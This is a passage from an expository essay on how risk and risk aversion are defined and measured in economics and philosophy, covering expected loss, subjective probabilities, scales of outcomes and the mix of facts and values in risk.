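Friedman and colleagues recommend assuming that people go by averages and explaining their choices by the constraints and opportunities they face. Suppose such a person's bank charges a fee of 3 whenever they lose more than 2. Gamble A is then worth 1 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, so they refuse it. Gamble B, which loses 1 or gains 15, never triggers the fee, so they accept it. An economist who saw only these choices might infer a sharply curved utility function, which predicts that the person would still refuse Gamble A if the bank dropped the fee. The fee explanation predicts that they would accept it, and the economist can find out about the fee without watching the person gamble.

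Taxes, bankruptcy rules and the chance to wait before deciding can have similar effects. Eckel adds that very poor people often look extremely risk-averse in experiments, perhaps because they urgently need a particular sum and the safe option covers it. Friedman and colleagues also attribute the declining value of extra money to circumstances. A child with pocket money buys the favourite toy first and less-liked toys afterwards, so each extra coin brings less enjoyment, although the child's liking for each toy never changes.

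George Stigler and Gary Becker made a similar argument earlier, urging economists to assume stable tastes and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes, as *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* (2023) recounts. The idea can still be circular. An economist who has found no fee, but supposes there must be one because Ida refused, has only replaced an invented taste with an invented circumstance. Friedman and colleagues call their approach interim and admit that they know of no complete theory to replace curved utility.

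### Expected loss and standard deviation

Friedman and colleagues also want "risk" to mean possible harm again, and they favour expected loss as its measure. To see whether the change would matter, they calculated expected loss and standard deviation for two sets of 121 lotteries. In the first set, all outcomes between a lowest and a highest amount were equally likely. The lowest amount ranged from −10 to 0 and the highest from 0 to 10. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 means they put the lotteries in the same order and −1 means they reverse it. The second set used beta distributions, whose outcomes can bunch in the middle or towards either end, with amounts between −0.5 and 0.5. The rank correlation for this set was −0.12.

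The two measures can therefore agree fairly well or not at all, depending on the lotteries. Part of the disagreement arises because the lotteries in each set have different averages, which has little to do with harm and spread. Adding the same amount to every payoff lowers a lottery's expected loss without changing its standard deviation. Gambles A and B are a cleaner comparison because their averages are equal, and the two measures still disagree about them.

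These calculations don't show which measure people respond to. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2010 study on that question by Todd Feldman, who built an index of investors' recent losses. The index predicted the later returns of a large set of mutual funds better than popular indexes based on dispersion did. Friedman and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because nobody knows the true probabilities in financial markets.

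Eckel points out that expected loss doesn't distinguish between gambles that can't lose money. A sure €50 and a ticket with equal chances of paying €100 or nothing both have an expected loss of zero, so expected loss can't explain why anyone prefers the €50. If people regard the €50 as already theirs, the ticket's expected loss becomes €25, but the measure again depends on a starting point that differs from person to person.

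The same difficulty weakens their attack on the theory of prudence, which they call "scientifically vacuous". They suspect that people who choose prudently simply dislike bad outcomes, which expected loss or value at risk would capture directly. The pair of gambles that tests for prudence is a counterexample to the expected-loss explanation. One pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise, and the other pays 6 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. If losses are measured from the gambles' common average of 3, both have an expected loss of 0.75, so expected loss can't explain why a prudent person prefers the second. If losses are measured from 2 instead, the first has the larger expected loss.

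### How stable are measured attitudes?

Eckel's 115 subjects are a small sample, and psychologists at the University of Basel complained in a short review that *Risky Curves* leaves out the self-report measures popular in psychology. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap, combining data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. It estimates each kind of measure's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error, and how closely different measures of the same kind agree.

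| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in tasks | Share of risky choices among lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025), two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher.

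Random error explains some of this disagreement. Two measures with reliabilities r and s can't be expected to correlate above √(rs), even if they measure the same thing. For two tasks that each have a reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.25, and Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20, so tasks with gambles may agree about as well as such noisy measures can. For a task and a self-description, the limit is about 0.39, far above the 0.1 they found. These limits are rough because they rest on averages over many measures. But Bagaïni and colleagues also concluded that error is not the main reason for the disagreement, since differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations.

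Self-descriptions bear on the charge of circularity because they are not choices. If people who say that they like taking risks then take more of them, the explanation uses evidence independent of the choices it explains. Bagaïni and colleagues report that past studies support the predictive value of some self-descriptions, but that such studies are scarce. Eckel knows of some studies that link choices in tasks to health or financial behaviour, but calls the evidence neither strong nor consistent. Even a self-description that predicted behaviour well would not free the economist's explanation from circularity. Someone who agrees that they are "willing to take risks" is probably using the word "risks" in its everyday sense, so their answer is little evidence of the curvature of a utility function.

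### Mistakes

If many choices are mistakes, people's attitudes to risk may be steadier than their choices suggest. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. The students faced the same options in several forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same final odds. When a student's answers did not match, the experimenters showed the student both and asked whether the two situations called for different choices. The student could change one answer, both or neither.

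Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end. Some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, so Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already matched. Students changed those only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs. One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at a later step depending on whether they had themselves turned down a sure sum earlier, and this rate was 13.9% before reconsideration and 14.2% after.

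This is good evidence that much of the noise in such experiments comes from errors that people want to correct. It is weaker evidence of a stable underlying attitude, because the share of choices that were the same in both sessions was only four percentage points higher for reconsidered answers (72.2%) than for first answers (68.1%). The second session also used the same kind of questions as the first, so the experiment did not test whether the attitudes predict anything else.

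*Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) argues that refusing a modest bet may be a mistake. Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, which together have only about one chance in 700 of losing money. Rabin and Bazerman think that people judge each risk alone, although they will face thousands of them. They cite an experiment in which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered students 150 favourable gambles together. Only 49% accepted, and the students put the chance of an overall loss at about one in four, when it was one in 300. When Benartzi and Thaler showed students a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted. The picture changed what the students knew, but it probably did not change the curvature of their utility functions.

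People's attitudes to risk also differ between gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. This pair of choices gives a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, is better, with a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250. No one who likes money and maximises the expected utility of final wealth would make the majority's choices, however risk-averse they are.

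Benjamin and colleagues found no clear change in students' average risk aversion after the students corrected their inconsistencies. This need not conflict with Rabin and Bazerman, because the students were choosing an income for their whole retirement, and Rabin thinks the declining value of extra money is a good explanation of risk aversion when the stakes are that large.

### Explanation and definition

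None of these findings counts against the definitions of risk and risk aversion. One gamble is a mean-preserving spread of another whether or not anyone has a stable attitude to spreads. A risk-averse person is someone who always prefers getting a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble. Even if nobody fit that definition for long, or at all, it would still be coherent and would not be circular.

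The findings do affect people who use the definitions. An adviser who compares a gamble's Aumann–Serrano index with estimates of the population's risk aversion needs those estimates to hold for the client's decision, not only for the choices that produced them. Aumann and Serrano's duality condition concerns people with fixed utility functions. If real investors do not have them, the theorem remains true, but the index is a less useful guide to what those investors would accept. The same index can also be derived from a bound on repeated losses, and that bound is unaffected because it follows from the probabilities alone.

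Friedman and colleagues argue that risk should mean harm, partly because people's choices do not track dispersion. This moves from a claim about explanation to one about definition. Even if nobody's choices tracked dispersion, that would show that people do not much mind it. To conclude that dispersion is not risk, we would also have to assume that risk must be whatever people dislike, which is Machina and Rothschild's principle again.

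Their argument from usage avoids this assumption. In June 2012, they looked at the ten most downloaded papers with "risk" in the title in a large database of mostly financial research. Six used the word for exposure to harm, three for dispersion and one for both. The sample is small, but it is evidence of what even specialists mean by the word, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choices among gambles. It doesn't show how to measure harm, though, and two possible measures, expected loss and the probability of loss, rank A and B in opposite orders.

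## What a distribution already assumes: probabilities and a scale of outcomes

Expected loss, variance, the spread order and both indices of riskiness start from a gamble's distribution. So does current theory, where *Risk-insurance parity* defines a risk preference as one that depends only on that distribution. But a distribution consists of probabilities and numbers that measure the outcomes, and economists have derived both from people's preferences. If they can be obtained only that way, every measure computed from a distribution depends on preferences.

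### Where the probabilities come from

Gamble A has clear probabilities because a coin toss decides it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the only clear cases of known probabilities are idealised ones like this, with dice or coins that everyone assumes to be fair. Engineers can treat the failure rate of a well-tested component as known, but for a new type of component they rely on experts' estimates. Even good failure rates for each component may not be enough to work out the risk of several failing together. If each of three safety valves fails one time in a thousand, the chance that all three fail is more than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. Nobody has a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes of a pension fund's investments.

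Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to get probabilities from preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win €100 if it rains tomorrow than €100 if it stays dry must consider rain more likely. If they like the bet on rain exactly as much as a €100 bet that at least one of two fair coins will land tails, their probability of rain is 3/4. If a person's preferences meet Savage's conditions, one set of probabilities fits all such comparisons, and the person maximises expected utility with them.

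This would make the distribution depend on one disputed theory of choice. Machina and Schmeidler's *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992) avoids that dependence. It still derives probabilities from preferences, but without assuming or implying expected utility, so people who choose as most do among Allais's tickets can have subjective probabilities too.

Subjective probabilities also differ from person to person. Suppose a football match, rather than a coin, decides whether Gamble A loses 3 or gains 5. Tom thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so for him the gamble's Aumann–Serrano riskiness is 7.7. Ida gives the gain a probability of 70%, so for her the riskiness is 2.8. They apply the same formula to different distributions, so a regulator who wants one figure for everyone has to decide whose probabilities to use.

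We could instead admit only objective chances, such as long-run frequencies. This fits one feature of ordinary speech. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk of being poisoned by it, because it has no poison. But the definition then leaves out most investments, though it still covers casinos and some kinds of insurance.

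Bruno de Finetti would have rejected even these cases, since he held that "probability does not exist". According to Costa's *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, de Finetti was denying that probability is an objective property of the world, not that people have degrees of belief. On de Finetti's view, the coin's probability of one half is also an opinion, although nearly everyone shares it.

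The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposes defining risk without probabilities. On his account, an event is risky if it happens in some possible world close to the actual one, and the further away the nearest such world is, the smaller the risk. An objection in the encyclopedia is that nobody has said clearly how to measure this distance.

### Belief or value

Savage's method has a further difficulty, because a person may accept a bet on an event because they think it likely or because they would especially value money if it happened. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man paralysed by a neurological illness. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he did not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she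 must think he has a 90% chance of recovery.

But she loves her husband, and a dollar might be worth more to her if he were well. If it were worth three times as much, her indifference would imply a 75% chance of recovery. Further bets would not help us decide between the two figures, because expected utility multiplies each state's probability by the utility of what happens in that state. If we triple the utilities in one state and cut its probability to a third relative to the other's, every choice stays the same.

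*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) reports the economist Edi Karni's general statement of the problem and illustrates it with dollars and yen. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 and one that pays a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to them in both cases, they consider the two rates equally likely. If instead a yen is worth the same to them in both cases, and each further yen counts equally, they give the rate of 100 a probability of 2/3. The probabilities we infer from their bets therefore depend on which currency we assume is worth the same to them at either rate.

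Robert Aumann, who later co-authored the Aumann–Serrano index, raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using an example like the wife's. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) cites Karni's later argument that Savage's own postulates also support utility that varies with the state.

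The ambiguity is harmless for predicting which bets someone will accept. Nau (1995), in *Coherent Decision Analysis with Inseparable Probabilities and Utilities*, found that small gambles reveal a person's probabilities distorted by how much they value money in each state, and their utilities with the opposite distortion. The distortions cancel, so the gambles still contain enough information to solve the person's decision problem.

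Changes in the probabilities and utilities that cancel in expected utility do not cancel when we measure risk, because a measure of risk uses the probabilities without the utilities. If the husband has a 90% chance of recovery, his wife's insurance policy is a fair bet, so its Aumann–Serrano riskiness is infinite. If he has a 75% chance, she gains $15,000 on average from the policy and its riskiness is about $38,000. Every choice she makes among bets on his health is consistent with either probability, and so with either value of riskiness.

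Rewarding her for an accurate forecast does not solve the problem either. Tsakas shows that a common method, which takes away more money the further the forecast is from what happens, gives her a reason to exaggerate. If she is risk-neutral, believes he has a 75% chance of recovering and values money three times as much if he does, she does best by reporting 90%.

Tsakas's solution is to ask her about something else. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the drug, but she does not know whether he got it. The procedure has three steps:

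1. Find out, from rewarded forecasts, how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. Say the answers are 80% and 40%.
2. Find the chance of recovery that makes these answers average to the known 50%. It is 25%, because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.
3. Work out her belief for the case in which he gets the placebo, which is the belief she would have had without the trial. The chance that he recovers without the drug is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the chance that he gets the placebo is 0.5, so the answer is 10%.

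The method assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which treatment he had. This is more plausible than assuming she does not care whether he recovers, but it is still an assumption about her preferences, and no choice among bets can test it.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) avoids confusing belief with value by asking people to rank probability distributions directly. These rankings determine their utilities. The method is useful for finding out what people want, but it can't supply the probabilities because it takes them as given.

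What a belief is determines whether all this makes probability depend on preferences. Tsakas assumes that the wife has an actual belief, which her choices reveal imperfectly. If so, her preferences are only our evidence of that belief, and the distribution depends on what she believes, not on what she wants. De Finetti defined a person's probabilities as the rates at which they are willing to bet, and Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, sides with him against later attempts to separate beliefs from values. If they are right, a subjective distribution already depends on its owner's preferences, and so does anything we calculate from it.

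### An average needs a scale

Even if we agree on the probabilities, we need a scale for the outcomes to calculate an average. Suppose the choice is between a sure 100 and an even chance of 50 or 200. In money, the gamble averages 125, so neither option is a mean-preserving spread of the other. On a logarithmic scale, 50 is as far below 100 as 200 is above it, so the gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the sure 100. Someone who dislikes all mean-preserving spreads on the logarithmic scale rejects the gamble, while someone who is risk-neutral in money takes it.

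Changing euros into cents, or Celsius into Fahrenheit, makes no difference, because the whole scale stretches or shifts evenly. Uneven changes do matter, and they can occur when we switch between two equally valid physical measures. Take a journey of 60 kilometres, at either a steady 40 km/h or an even chance of 30 or 60 km/h. The uncertain speed averages 45 km/h, so the gamble looks favourable. But the journey takes an hour and a half at the steady speed and either one or two hours otherwise, so in hours the gamble is a mean-preserving spread. Whether the uncertain journey is better on average therefore depends on whether we care about speed or time.

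First-degree dominance still holds after any change of scale that keeps better outcomes above worse ones, but the spread order may not. Any sure outcome strictly between a gamble's worst and best outcomes is the gamble's average on some such scale. For example, a sure 4 is the average of Gamble A if we give a loss of 3 the value 0, a gain of 4 the value ½ and a gain of 5 the value 1.

This limits the earlier defence of the spread order. That defence assumed only that a sure sum is less risky than any gamble with the same average, but which gambles have the same average depends on the scale. The rule about noise also depends on the scale, since noise that doubles or halves a payment averages zero in logarithms but raises the average in money. Gambles A and B have the same average in money, but in logarithms B has the higher average for someone with wealth of 4, and A for someone with wealth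 of 10.

How gambles combine can determine a scale of outcomes without reference to anyone's taste for risk, but different ways of combining them determine different scales. An insurer that takes on thousands of independent gambles of similar size has good reason to use money, because it ends up with close to the average money outcome per gamble, whatever its owners feel about risk. If a person keeps reinvesting everything in the same gamble, the result depends instead on the average logarithm of the factor by which each round multiplies their wealth.

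### Risk aversion from rankings alone

Yonatan Aumann doubts that we have any special reason to treat a gamble's average payoff in money as its natural value. Most economists assume that people are risk-averse, so they can't justify this choice by saying that people value gambles at their average. An average in money also doesn't help when the outcomes are temperature, health or love. Someone may prefer an office at a sure 40°F to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F, but it is unclear whether that is risk aversion, because nothing makes degrees Fahrenheit the right scale.

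In expected utility theory, nobody prefers a sure outcome to a gamble if they consider it worse than everything the gamble can produce. Aumann's first definition of risk aversion starts from this fact, but a long series of choices can still leave someone with a result they consider worse than what the gambles would have given. Suppose someone cares only about the total of their yearly winnings and has an absolute risk aversion of 0.1. Every year they choose the certainty equivalent of Gamble A, 0.22, over the gamble itself. Over many years, the gambles would have averaged roughly 1 a year. With probability 1, the total from the gambles eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, and this person prefers the larger total. Under Aumann's definition, a person is risk-averse if always taking the certainty equivalent leads with probability 1 to a sequence they rank below the one the gambles would have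 given. The gambles must neither grow without limit nor shrink towards nothing.

His second definition, which Scott Richard proposed in 1975, concerns hedging. Suppose a coin toss decides how well you eat today and tomorrow. Under one arrangement, you get one good meal and one bad one, and the coin decides which comes first. Under the other, the coin decides whether both meals are good or both are bad. Someone who always prefers arrangements of the first kind is risk-averse. Aumann proves that whether someone counts as risk-averse doesn't depend on which two goods or periods we use.

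Richard thought he had described a new type of risk aversion. Aumann shows that, apart from a technical condition on how quickly risk aversion may fade, both definitions agree with Arrow and Pratt's if we measure outcomes on a scale that the economist Gérard Debreu described in the 1950s. Debreu's scale gives each good in a bundle a number, so that the person prefers whichever bundle has the larger sum. We can construct it from choices between bundles that involve no gambles.

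This scale changes who counts as risk-averse. For someone who values each year's income by its logarithm and adds up the years, an even chance of 50 or 200 has the same average value as a sure 100. If this person maximises the expected sum, they are neutral towards risk. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility therefore describes a risk-neutral person, and Cramer's square root describes one who likes risk. The standard economic model of saving, which adds up the utilities of separate years, also makes everyone risk-neutral. Aumann argues that this model leaves no role for attitudes to risk, because any two people who agree about sure outcomes must also agree about gambles.

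In Aumann's example, a retired person refuses a coin toss between tripling their savings and losing them all. Like Bengt Hansson's gambler with the favourite book, this person may be neutral towards risk.

The scale depends on the assumption that a person's ranking of one good does not depend on how much they have of the others. Aumann admits that this is not quite accurate. For example, someone who ate Chinese food today may not want it tomorrow. If the assumption is close enough to the truth, the definitions break the circle between risk and risk aversion, because they take the scale from preferences that involve no risk. Risk still depends on preferences, however, and it becomes less objective, because people who value sure outcomes differently have different scales. An even chance of 50 or 200 can therefore be a mean-preserving spread of 100 for one person and a favourable gamble for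 another.

Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026) measures outcomes by how well off they leave a person. It treats utility as a mixture of welfare and the person's attitude to risk in welfare, so two people with the same utility function can differ in both. A spread in welfare may be closer to what matters about risk than a spread in money, but a regulator can't read clients' welfare from a fund's accounts the way it can read amounts in euros.

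### Eggs instead of money

Many outcomes have no obvious numbers at all. In an example of Savage's, a friend has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten:

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
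| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Davies points out in *Rethinking Risk* that expected utility theory can assign a utility to each of these outcomes, but that we can't say whether the utility function is concave, because the outcomes aren't measured as quantities. Yet breaking the egg straight into the bowl seems riskier than using the saucer.

In such cases we can still compare people's attitudes to risk, though ranking the options themselves by risk is harder. If Tom would choose any of the three options over some sure outcome, and Ida would choose only the two that avoid the bowl, Tom is less risk-averse than Ida in Yaari's sense. Pratt's condition that Ida's utility is a concave function of Tom's also needs no units, as long as the two rank sure outcomes alike.

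Davies borrows an idea from the psychologist Lola Lopes, that people want to reach an aspiration level and regard an option as risky if it is likely to fall short. A farmer who can't feed a family on safe crops may reasonably plant riskier ones for sale, because only those offer a chance of earning enough. Davies measures outcomes by utility rather than money, using the utilities that represent how the person would rank the options if they did not mind risk. The risk of an option is then the chance that its utility falls below the aspiration level.

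The level is hard to choose. Survival, the status quo and the success of one's neighbours are all plausible, and they can give different answers. If outcomes are in money, Gamble B never loses more than 1, while A has an even chance of doing so. A is more likely to break even, with a probability of ½ against ⅛, but only B can pay 10.

Davies responds by taking every level into account. One option is better than another with respect to risk if it is at least as likely to reach each level. This is first-degree dominance, which doesn't rank A and B. It is also hardly a ranking by risk, since an option that is more likely to reach every level is better overall. For pairs that dominance doesn't rank, Davies gives each level a weight, which turns the risk-neutral utilities into final ones. The weights are the person's own, and the argument doesn't require them to produce an aversion to spreads.

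The method depends on the ranking the person would have without their attitude to risk, and nobody has observed that ranking. Davies concedes that this "may seem somewhat circular". It is circular if choices among gambles are the only evidence, because many pairs of risk-neutral utilities and weights then fit the same choices. Aumann's use of sure bundles, or the yardstick of Alaoui and Penta, could supply the scale, but only by bringing in further preferences.

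### Facts and values

Philosophers disagree about whether risk is a fact about the world, an attitude of the people who face it, or a mixture. According to the encyclopedia, objective risk in the risk sciences refers to frequencies, such as a smoker's roughly 50% chance of dying early from a smoking-related disease. Psychologists in the 1970s often treated subjective risk as a person's estimate of this figure. Later research found that people's judgments of how serious a danger is also depend on whether they can control it and whether it involves tampering with nature, so subjective and objective risk may differ even when a person knows the frequencies.

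Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the entry (and is not the Bengt Hansson of the gambler and his book), has defended the mixed position that risk involves both facts and values. The standard technical definition of risk, probability multiplied by severity, shows how. Suppose one accident has a 1% chance of killing ten people aged 80, and another has a 1% chance of killing five children. If severity is measured in deaths, the first carries twice the risk, 0.1 expected deaths against 0.05. If severity is measured in years of life lost, the second carries more. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so which accident carries more risk depends on someone's decision about what to count.

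A judgment of value can differ from a preference. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking and still agree that lung cancer is bad. A philosopher who thinks that some things are bad for people whatever they want could therefore define risk as possible harm without mentioning preferences. This definition would be strictly preference-free, but it would replace the dispute about risk with a dispute about what is good for people. A measure of risk needs a way to weigh harms against each other, and while most people would agree that death is a harm, far fewer would agree on how to weigh the deaths of ten old people against the deaths of five children.

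Values can also affect the probabilities. Before reporting that a chemical is dangerous, a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. The encyclopedia describes two mistakes, reporting a danger that does not exist and missing one that does. Scientists ordinarily try harder to avoid the first. But if an aircraft engine may be defective, almost everyone would rather delay the flight and find nothing wrong than miss a real defect. If tests of a new substance are inconclusive, a regulator who waits for scientific proof and one who acts on suspicion may treat its risk differently, although they have the same data and agree about how bad the illness would be.
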